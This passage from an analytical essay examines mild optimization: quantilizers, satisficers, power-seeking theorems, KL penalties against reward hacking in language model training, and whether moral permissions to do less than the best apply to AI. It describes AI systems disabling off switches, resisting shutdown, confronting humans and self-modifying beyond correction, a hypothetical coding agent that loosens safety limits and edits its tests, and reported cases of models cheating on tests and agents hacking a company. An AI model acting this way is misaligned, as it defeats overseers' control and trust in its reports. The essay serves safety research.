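Building a maximizer would score well on a quantilizer's proxy objective, so this plan will usually be in the top fraction q of plans from which the quantilizer chooses. But a quantilizer can take an action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If one human plan in ten million is to build an unrestricted maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses that plan with probability at most 1 in 100,000 per decision. A quantilizer can still build a maximizer, but it is much less prone to do so than a satisficer, which has no such limit.

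This depends on the step being rare in the base distribution, and it may not be. Engineers run optimizing software every day. Suppose 2% of engineers asked to cut a delivery company's costs would train an AI to minimize costs and put it in charge. With q at 0.02 or lower, the quantilizer might do this every time. If it quantilizes each step separately, it could also build a maximizer through a series of steps that are each common among programmers.

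Rerunning the system creates another difficulty. If only one base action in a thousand achieves anything useful, designers will discard the failures and try again. A useful action with a probability of one in a million then makes up one in a thousand of the useful results, even before quantilizing raises its probability.

An agent with a target range, such as a robot that needs five to seven apples, would reject a plan to build an apple maximizer, because the maximizer would bring back 300. But the robot could still build a machine that maximizes the probability of getting exactly six. And if only the average number of apples has to be in the range, it could build the apple maximizer with a probability of 2% and otherwise do nothing, since 0.02 × 300 = 6. To exclude these plans, designers need the secondary criteria that Dima and colleagues propose, such as low variance or similarity to ordinary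 human behaviour.

### A theorem about most goals

An agent that stays moderate may still act like a maximizer by keeping its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that agents following many different decision rules tend to do this, which in the paper's models includes staying alive. Turner and others had shown the same for maximizers in 2021. The newer theorem replaces maximizing with a weaker condition called retargetability.

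Think of a decision rule as something that takes a goal, meaning a value for each possible outcome, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if designers can turn any goal that makes the agent favour A into one that makes it favour B by swapping values between outcomes. If there are always *n* such swaps, and they lead to different goals, then

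(permutations of a goal that favour B) ≥ *n* × (permutations that favour A)

where a permutation is any way of reassigning the same values to the outcomes.

Suppose people ask an agent to shut down. Shutting down leads to one final state, and staying on lets the agent reach any of three others. The four states are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, which gives 24 permutations. The table shows how many of them make the agent more likely to shut down than to stay on. The satisficer accepts any state worth at least 5.

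| Decision rule | Shutdown more likely | Equally likely | Staying on more likely | Average chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 6 | 0 | 18 | 25% |
| Satisficing, with a random choice among acceptable states | 0 | 12 | 12 | 25% |
| Quantilizing, q = 50%, uniform base distribution | 0 | 12 | 12 | 25% |
| Best of two random draws | 0 | 0 | 24 | 25% |
| Satisficing, but shutting down whenever that is acceptable | 12 | 0 | 12 | 50% |
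| Quantilizing, q = 50%, base distribution with 97% on shutdown | 24 | 0 | 0 | 97% |

The theorem covers the first four rules. Turner and Tadepalli show that it also covers every other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including softmax and even choosing the worst option. The last column helps explain why. Across the 24 permutations, each state has each value equally often, so a rule that depends only on values must choose each of the four states equally often on average, and three of those states require staying on.

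The last two rules are exceptions because they depend on something besides value. One breaks ties in favour of shutting down, and the other has a base distribution in which nearly everyone asked to stop does so. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability. This removes the feature meant to make quantilizers safe. Similarly, the theorem covers a range-seeking agent that picks at random among the plans in its range, but not one that also uses safety criteria unrelated to expected value.

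The theorem's random choices are also choices of outcomes rather than actions, so they require some competence. A driver who picks a city at random still has to stay on the road to get there. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game full of traps. DQN, a learning method from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room whatever reward it received, so it could not be retargeted to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, probably can be. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

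### What "most goals" leaves open

"Most" refers to permutations of a goal, each counted equally. It doesn't measure how likely designers are to choose such a goal, since people don't pick goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. They also set aside cases in which the AI shares human interests or its decision rule is not retargetable.

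In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) makes this objection to the 2021 theorem. An agent acts on the goal it has, so how it would behave with a shuffled goal is little evidence of what it will do. The theorem would matter more if small changes in training could easily have produced the shuffled goals, but showing that requires separate evidence.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how we describe outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had ten final states in the example above and staying on still led to three, a maximizer would enter Dreamland in 10 out of 13 permutations. Either designers can solve the problem this easily, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much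 the same, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

This objection also applies to the 2022 theorem, which relies on the same kind of counting, but the objection doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate view. It argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because the agent's options don't differ clearly in how much power they offer. The prediction becomes more reliable if the agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

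### Modest goals and conflict with people

An AI that wants only a limited number of paperclips may still expect people to interfere, and it would be more certain to succeed if it prevented that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation could rationally try to end its dependence on humans, so that nobody could switch it off.

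Whether a satisficer disables its off switch depends on its threshold. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of finishing its task if it leaves the switch alone, and a 99.9% chance if it disables it. A maximizer disables the switch. A satisficer that requires a 95% chance may do either, while one that requires 98% has to disable it, unless it can improve its chances in a gentler way. Now suppose many people object to the task, so the chance with a working switch is only 40%. Both satisficers then have a reason to resist. Even a modest goal can therefore cause conflict if people are likely to stop the agent from achieving it.

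One reply, from a reader of Armstrong's post, is that a satisficer might make small requests that people would probably grant, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar trade-off. In the model, an agent gains from confronting humans only if it gives enough weight to the future and would lose little enough by confronting them, compared with the risk of shutdown. A short-sighted agent gains nothing from confrontation even when shutdown is quite likely, which suggests that short tasks are safer than open-ended ones. But agents lose less by confronting humans as they become more powerful, so this reply is weakest for the systems that cause the most concern.

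*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that incentives could restrain even a greedy AI that is stronger than people. If people can move between rival AIs, an AI that takes everything loses future income because people leave. If they can't move, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI does better by taking only part of what they make. This restraint works only while the AI benefits from what people produce.

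Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI with several values might find power useful and still refuse to disempower anyone to get it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its strength isn't enough to predict behaviour. A satisficer that values only the number of paperclips has no other value to weigh against even a weak incentive, so Thorstad's reply is a better argument for giving an agent other values than for giving it a threshold.

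### Checking the changes an agent makes

Designers could also require a check before an agent changes itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a program that compares a proposed replacement with the current agent and accepts or rejects it. The paper proves that for sufficiently expressive agents, no checker that always reaches a verdict can be both sound (approving only improvements) and complete (approving every improvement).

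A checker for mildness would probably face a similar limit, since it would have to determine what a program will do. But if the current agent is good enough, a designer who wants moderation can accept an incomplete checker, because blocking some harmless improvements does little harm. The simplest sound checker rejects everything, which keeps the agent from rewriting itself but not from building a maximizer elsewhere.

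*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that shaping an agent's rewards and monitoring its behaviour are not enough if the agent can change how it learns or which edits it accepts. Such an agent could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. For a satisficer, this means that people have to keep control of the threshold and the rule for choosing among acceptable plans after setting them.

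Experiments could show how often a particular system takes the step Armstrong feared. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives language models tools to rewrite their own prompts, in one condition without any assigned goal and in another with the task of making themselves happier. Researchers could adapt this by giving a model a modest target and three ways to reach it: doing the work, delegating it to a limited system, or delegating it to an unrestricted optimizer. By varying the effort each option takes, they could test whether the model favours the unrestricted optimizer or merely finds it acceptable. For a quantilizer, they would also need to measure how often the base distribution launches optimizers, particularly among useful actions. To test the worry about conflict, they could vary how likely people are to interrupt the task and record when the agent starts to resist. The results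 would apply only to the systems and options tested, so a more capable agent that could find new ways to delegate would need testing again.

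## Does milder optimization prevent harm from a misspecified objective?

A mildly optimizing agent can still have the wrong objective, but designers hope it will do less damage because it is less likely to choose the plans that a faulty proxy overrates. Researchers have examined this idea using theorems, simulated games and, more recently, language models.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's true reward for any outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows how the agent's environment works. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and maximizes the proxy.

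They compare this agent with two others. One knows nothing about its environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best result the designer can expect from such an agent is the "contemporary value". The other agent understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The best result the designer can expect from this agent is the "primordial value".

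In the situations that worry Marklund and colleagues, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic, a worse result for the designer than leaving the robot on the floor.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. There are then fewer power cuts, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent would be much safer because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

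### How much information a safe objective needs

The designer could fix this particular flaw by forbidding the agent to touch the safety limits. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any failure once they have identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their main theorem puts this in terms of information. If a maximizer's expected performance reaches the safety threshold *t*, then the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward must be at least

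(1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

where *b* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. To find *p*, take each outcome in turn and ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these probabilities is *p*.

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001. The expression in square brackets is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The factor 1/*p* is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Describing one safe outcome isn't enough if the agent almost certainly won't be able to reach it, so the designer also has to provide for all the other cases.

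Half a gigabyte would be manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because an outcome for the coding agent is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to provide for millions or billions of them. This estimate seems too quick. The bracketed expression depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe history, not on how long that history is. If one history in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about ten bits, however long the histories were. Safe histories would have to be almost unimaginably rare for this to take terabytes.

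The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same probability distribution. Learning that one outcome is terrible would then reveal nothing about any other, even one that differed by a single character in a log file. But people tend to judge similar outcomes similarly. A designer who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them, so a short instruction can cover an enormous number of outcomes.

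Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version for outcomes that fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the probability of reaching a group. They argue that grouping outcomes may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. A group would then be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

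That is plausible for small groups, such as histories that differ only in a timestamp, but less plausible for broad ones. A competent agent could nearly always bring about some history in which the grid runs normally for a day, even if it couldn't choose the exact history. If any group had a *p* close to 1, the minimum in the example above would fall to about 4 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe objective is hard to write, though it wouldn't show that one is easy to write either, since 4 bits is only a lower bound. So how well the theorem describes real systems depends on how people's preferences group outcomes together, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic patterns to future work.

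### Goldilocks' Law

The same model gives some support to milder optimization. Marklund and colleagues restrain the agent by penalizing it for departing from a base policy. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If D is the base distribution over plans and P is the distribution the agent actually uses, then

KL(P ‖ D) = Σ P(*a*) × ln(P(*a*)/D(*a*))

This is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the agent favours plans that are rare in D. The agent picks the P that maximizes

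average proxy score − β × KL(P ‖ D)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The solution is to choose each plan with a probability proportional to D(*a*) × exp(score/β), which is the softmax rule with each plan weighted by its base probability.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a restrained agent can do better than the contemporary value even if the proxy carries very little information. For any limit on the number of bits, some proxy within that limit achieves this at some penalty strength. They call this Goldilocks' Law because the agent must optimize neither too much nor too little. The proof requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the base distribution differ in true value. It doesn't assume that rewards are independent across outcomes.

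In a hypothetical example, a base policy responds to a faulty program by ignoring the fault 50% of the time, fixing it 49.9% of the time, and disabling the tests 0.1% of the time. The proxy score matches the true value for ignoring the fault (both 0) and for fixing it (both 1), but disabling the tests has a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −10.

| Penalty strength β | Chance of disabling the tests | Average proxy score | Average true value |
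|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 2.71 | −8.40 |

A little optimization helps, because it mostly leads the agent to fix the fault instead of ignoring it. With more optimization, the harm from disabling the tests outweighs the gain from fixing the fault. The proxy score increases with each row of the table, so a designer who looked only at that score would choose the worst row.

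Goldilocks' Law shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not that a designer's actual proxy is suitable or that anyone can find the right β. The proof uses a proxy made from a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. With that kind of proxy, relaxing the penalty slightly always helps, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. The agent also only has to beat the contemporary value, which may be as low as that of a robot lying on the floor.

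A KL penalty also restrains an agent less reliably than quantilizing does. In the coding example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 never ignores the fault, disables the tests only 0.2% of the time, and has an average true value of 0.98. The penalized agent with β = 0.5 disables the tests 8.8% of the time, although its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.61, close to the quantilizer's 0.69. The quantilizer can at most double the probability of any plan, whereas the KL penalty restricts only an average over plans, so one rare plan can become very likely if its score is high enough. If disabling the tests scored 30 instead of 3, the quantilizer would behave as before, but the penalized agent would disable them more than 99.9% of the time even with β = 2. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that KL penalties can fail in this way when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability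 of an error falls only slowly as its size grows.

### When quantilizing gives no useful guarantee

The quantilizer's own guarantee weakens if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Carey shows by how much. Suppose that no action is better than its proxy score by more than *c*, and that the hidden effects of the human demonstrations average at least −*k*. The true value that a quantilizer can guarantee is then

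average proxy score − *k*/q − *c*(1 − q)/q

Taylor's original bound is the special case where *c* is zero. The last term is needed because the quantilizer may discard demonstrations whose hidden benefits were offsetting harms in the ones it keeps. The table uses the earlier example, in which proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and *k* is 0.5.

| Largest hidden benefit, *c* | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
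|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 74 | 90 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 73 | 81 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 64 | 0 |
| 100 | 49.5 | −26 | −810 |

If actions have no hidden benefits, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee of the three. If an action can be 10 points better than its score, q = 0.5 is best, and if it can be 100 points better, imitating people is best. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

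This describes the worst case, and quantilizing may still work well where it has no guarantee. In 2019, Carey tested it on three simulated tasks whose proxies were known to go wrong.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True objective | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
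| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

(Carey's figures for the two people who recorded the Hopper demonstrations add up to 3,735.) For each task, he trained neural networks to copy the top fraction q of the demonstrations, as ranked by the proxy, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. He ran each version five times from different random starting points. He compared these quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

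The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. So the experiments support the claim that maximizing a bad proxy is worse than staying close to human behaviour, but they give little reason to select the highest-scoring human behaviour.

The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer has a useful guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Hopper has no such guarantee, yet quantilizing worked best there. The guarantee covers only an ideal quantilizer, and some of Carey's learned from very small samples, such as the top 1% of 380 pinball games, which is about four games.

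### Penalties in language model training

Developers already use KL penalties to train language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

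Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to the way a reward model compresses many human concerns into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better answers. Stronger optimization then pushes the model being trained towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features such as length or a confident tone start to determine the score.

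Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out exactly how much reward a language model can gain for a given penalty. If training finds the best possible P, then

gain in average score = β × [KL(P ‖ D) + KL(D ‖ P)]

In the coding example with β = 1, the two divergences are about 0.126 and 0.127, which add up to the 0.25 rise in the average proxy score. Developers can estimate the gain before training, using only the base model's answers and their scores. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the estimate typically required fewer than a thousand answers per prompt.

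The formula measures gains in whatever score the model is trained on. To see what happens to the true reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a model trained on a proxy with one trained on the true reward under the same penalty. An answer that the proxy overrates by *e* points gets an extra weight of

exp(*e*/β)

Overrating an answer by 3 points multiplies its weight by about 20 when β is 1, about 400 when β is 0.5, and over 160,000 when β is 0.25. This explains why developers may see no problem with a proxy for some time, then see performance drop sharply when they weaken the penalty.

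One remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* with *n* reward models, so four times as many models would roughly halve it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging won't correct an error that all the models share, such as when every model counts passed tests and none checks whether the tests still work.

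They also compared training methods on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving safe answers to prompts meant to elicit harmful ones. The base models had about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-*n* sampling, with up to 10,000 answers per prompt, came close to the highest possible reward for each amount of KL divergence. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. A developer who wants to stay near the base model can therefore get more reward from best-of-*n* sampling, but this requires generating many more answers and helps only as long as a higher reward means a better answer.

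### Finding where to stop

In best-of-*n* sampling, true quality can start to fall once the number of samples, *n*, passes a point called the hacking threshold. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under its assumptions, average true quality has at most one turning point as *n* increases. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can therefore search for the peak without trying every *n*.

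The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true score, and calculates the setting at which a little more optimization would no longer raise average true quality. It can tune ordinary best-of-*n* sampling or two milder variants. Soft best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and chooses one by a softmax rule instead of always taking the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-Poisson sampling draws a random number of answers and takes the one with the highest proxy score. It closely approximates the ideal KL-penalized distribution, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly for a language model.

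In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The researchers made the proxy agree with the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-*n* sampling with the right setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* sampling when *n* was around 50 or more.

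The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers treated an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the truth and used its judgements to train much smaller proxy models. They trained these proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When hacking occurred, the researchers found settings for all three methods that avoided the decline, and they note that an ordinary search over settings is enough to find a good one. When a proxy disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best setting for soft best-of-*n* sampling ignored the proxy and used the base model's answers.

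These results show that milder selection can prevent losses from a faulty score if someone has access to the true one. In practice, developers might use a slower and more expensive reward model for this one-time calibration, but that model could also have flaws. Calibration can also miss rare errors, so the method is better suited to common, moderate errors than to rare disasters. If one answer in a thousand exploits the scorer and the developer checks 500 answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them does, and the developer would then see no reason to limit the number of samples.

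### Reward hacking in 2026

The problem also occurs outside simulated games and small models. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

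The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges some cheating.

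In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents had found a way to cheat on a test and then worked for days to get its scorer to accept the cheats.

In both cases, capable systems put a great deal of effort into raising their scores instead of doing the task. Neither case shows whether milder optimization would have helped. To find out, developers would have to train versions of the same model with different penalties and compare how often each version cheats.

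### Stronger agents and the cost of restraint

Even a successful comparison might not apply to later models. In the coding example, β = 1 was the best setting in the table when disabling the tests scored 3. If a more capable agent found a version of this plan that scored 10 and was just as rare in the base policy, it would disable the tests 92% of the time under the same penalty. A penalty tuned on one agent may be far too weak for the next, and designers could not learn this from measurements on the older agent.

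The base policy is also different for language models. In Goldilocks' Law, the base policy contains no information about the world, which is why it is safe. A language model's base policy is an earlier version of the same model, which already contains a great deal of information and may already cheat. Marklund and colleagues also mention early stopping, which restrains an agent by ending its training before it has learned too much about its environment. But they note that developers usually deploy a model with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximizing anything. It is an open question whether their theorems about maximizers apply to such a system.

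It is also hard to tell how much value is lost through restraint. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the good it can do, and they regard reducing risk without this sacrifice as an important open problem. Developers can estimate how much proxy reward they lose by strengthening a penalty, but the effect on true value may be different. In the coding example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the average proxy score by 0.31 but raises the average true value by 0.69. If it were impossible to disable the tests, and the base policy fixed the fault half the time, the same change would lower the average true value from 0.88 to 0.73. A designer who doesn't know whether the proxy has a serious flaw can't tell whether a stronger penalty is reducing true value or preventing a disaster.

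## Do the moral reasons for satisficing apply to an AI?

Designers would have much less reason to weaken an AI's optimization if they knew its objective had no flaws. The moral case for satisficing doesn't depend on such flaws, because people can accept that a ranking of outcomes is correct and still claim that they may do less than the best. This moral case may not apply to an AI at all.

### Four differences

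Philosophers defend two kinds of permission to choose less than the best option. Chappell and Weber limit how much burden morality can place on an agent. Tucker's principle lets an agent pass up an improvement because she already has enough. The table compares both with mild optimization.

| | Limit on burden | Enough good | Mild optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agent stops short | Doing the best would ask too much of it | It already has enough | The proxy may overrate the highest-scoring plans |
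| What the threshold measures | Effort, or extra good per unit of burden | How good the outcome is | Rank in a base distribution, or a range for some quantity |
| How it chooses among acceptable options | As it likes | As it likes | At random, sometimes with added safety criteria |
| Does the reason survive if the objective is known to be correct? | Yes, if doing better is burdensome | Yes | Mostly not |

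The difference in the third row is important. A donor who may stop at $15,000 may also give $30,000, and most people would admire the larger gift. A quantilizer isn't free to do more in this way, because the limit on harm depends on its choosing at random. An AI with only the moral permission could stop early or go to extremes, as it could under the rule that accepts any plan at least 95% likely to produce a pink car.

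### A perfect objective

Suppose designers knew that an AI's objective matched what people really want and that the AI predicted the results of its plans accurately. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer's guaranteed value was 100 − 50q minus an allowance for hidden costs. A perfect objective has no hidden costs, so the guaranteed value is 100 − 50q, which is 95 when q is 0.1 and 99.5 when q is 0.01. Restraint now only loses value, because the guaranteed value approaches 100 as the agent approaches a maximizer.

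The donor's position doesn't change, because the example assumed from the start that the ranking was correct. People who think the donor may stop at $15,000 don't base that view on doubt about whether saving ten lives is better than saving five.

We can also consider the reverse case, in which the objective is faulty but restraint is no burden. A coding agent loses nothing by leaving its tests unaltered, but its designers still have good reason to restrain it.

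The condition about accurate predictions is necessary because an AI with the right objective can still misjudge what a plan will do. If a few of its errors are very large, the plan that looks best may look best only because of one of them, so mild optimization can still help.

Setting a target range for a quantity such as global temperature would lose nothing, because a correct objective would also favour values within some range, but setting one for lives saved would still be a mistake.

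### An agent with nothing to give up

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper, is partly about how a moral theory changes when the agent is artificial instead of human. Under Chappell's limit on willpower, a machine that spends no willpower on anything has to do the most good it can, however low the limit is, because none of its alternatives can exceed it.

Chappell writes about people, but he already accepts this result for anyone who finds helping effortless, because they would only be following their own good impulses.

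Other rules based on sacrifice imply the same thing. Weber's rule, for example, weighs the extra good against the agent's extra burden. If the burden is always zero, the rule requires the act that does the most good. Suppose an AI manages a charitable fund of $30,000 that nobody needs for anything else. On the earlier scale, the four possible gifts are worth 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 units, and the rule requires the AI to give the full $30,000.

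Tucker's principle doesn't depend on sacrifice. If it applies to what an agent does for others, it would let the AI stop once the fund had saved enough lives. But it would then also permit pressing the button that makes an outcome worse for no reason.

The computer scientist James Gips pointed out early on, in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), that few people could live by utilitarianism all day, "but a robot could." He imagined a government or a philanthropist building thousands of such robots to help people, though he wondered whether we would like the consequences.

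Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, considers a deeper version of the complaint, Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism makes people set aside the projects and attachments that give their lives meaning. Grau thinks this objection has little force for robots, because designers need not give them such projects. It might even be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then make it suppress that life for the general good.

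Grau still opposes robots that treat people as utilitarianism recommends. A patient has a right not to be killed for their organs, whether the surgeon is a human or a robot. That right is a reason to prohibit such killings, but it isn't a reason for satisficing, because an agent can kill someone and still bring about a good enough outcome, as Mulgan's case of Mary on the bridge shows.

Chappell's rule is the same for people and machines, but it gives different verdicts because the same act may be hard for a person and easy for a machine. This is a reply to the objection that machines and people should meet the same moral standard. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* quotes a similar remark by Anderson, that immoral behaviour is immoral whether a machine or a human being is responsible.

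The idea of going beyond duty (supererogation) may depend on human limits. Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, argues that these limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another, so supererogation by a machine would need a very different justification, if it is possible at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fixed duties for everyone presuppose that people can generally act on them. A minimum that suits people with jobs, families and limited energy does not obviously apply to a machine that could do far more.

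Chappell's limit depends on blame, which is no easier to apply to an AI. Pengelly doubts that we understand machine agency well enough to judge whether a machine is culpable. Even if an AI did spend something like willpower, we would have trouble finding its limit.

All of this assumes that people are permitted to do less than the best and that machines might not be. *Must we be perfect?* (2021) denies that anyone has this permission, because the best act and the required act are always the same. On that view, the same requirement applies to an AI as to a person.

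### Whose sacrifice counts?

A machine can impose losses on other people even if it has nothing to lose itself. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, describes two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway. Another vehicle is about to hit car A, which has five occupants. Car A can escape only if car B drives off the road, sacrificing its one occupant. Della Foresta holds that the two cars must do this because it leads to the best result.

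If the occupant of B were driving, many people would say that morality can't require such a sacrifice. If each occupant's life counts as one unit and we ignore the other traffic, driving off the road does 4 units more good overall, and the driver loses 1. The ratio is 4, so any threshold above 4 lets the driver refuse. The car bears no burden, so if only the car's burden counts, Weber's rule requires it to leave the road.

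Designers could make the car treat its occupant's burden as its own. Della Foresta objects that a car built to protect its occupant in every situation would leave the five to be hurt, and that the best results require every car to be impartial. A satisficer could answer that the car acts for its occupant and should respect the limits on what morality can require of that person. But then the permission to do less than the best depends on whom the AI represents, and it wouldn't extend to an AI that acts for the public as a whole.

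A permission to do less than the best also leaves its owner free to do more than the minimum. Suppose an AI has access to the donor's $30,000 in savings. If it counts only the burdens on itself, it has to give everything away, and if it counts the burdens on the donor, it has to give at least $15,000. But the donor might want to give all of it, or none. The permission belongs to the donor, so the AI has reason to ask before giving anything.

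AI systems might also have interests. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses the possibility that artificial agents could have superhuman welfare needs or moral status, which could give them a strong claim on scarce resources even at humanity's expense. Limits on how much sacrifice morality can demand would then apply to AIs too, but wouldn't make them safer. If an AI could weigh its own losses 20 times as heavily as others' losses, as Scheffler's prerogative let the donor do, it could refuse to help at a loss of 50 units even if others would lose 1,000, or ten lives. Bryson argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations.

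*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a permission of this kind in a constitution for a "deontological agent". The agent may pursue personal ends within moral constraints, even when other actions would do more good. Designers who want restraint should be wary of this clause because it doesn't stop the agent from pursuing its own ends to extremes.

A cost to a machine can also be something that shows up only in its behaviour. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tested whether artificial agents kept helping as the cost of helping rose. Rising costs had less effect on agents whose reward function gave weight to others than on more self-interested agents. This result doesn't show that the agents lost anything that mattered to them. If such costs counted as moral burdens, designers could give an agent wider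 permissions just by training it to be more selfish.

Computing uses resources, although people supply them. Della Foresta considers the objection that a consequentialist machine would need to know nearly everything, and replies that it could use shortcuts, such as giving priority to its immediate surroundings. Like the flat-hunter who stops at 80, such a machine would satisfice only as a means to maximizing. It should search for longer if computing took fewer resources, and it would have no reason to reject a better plan it had already found.

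### Doubt about its own moral judgement

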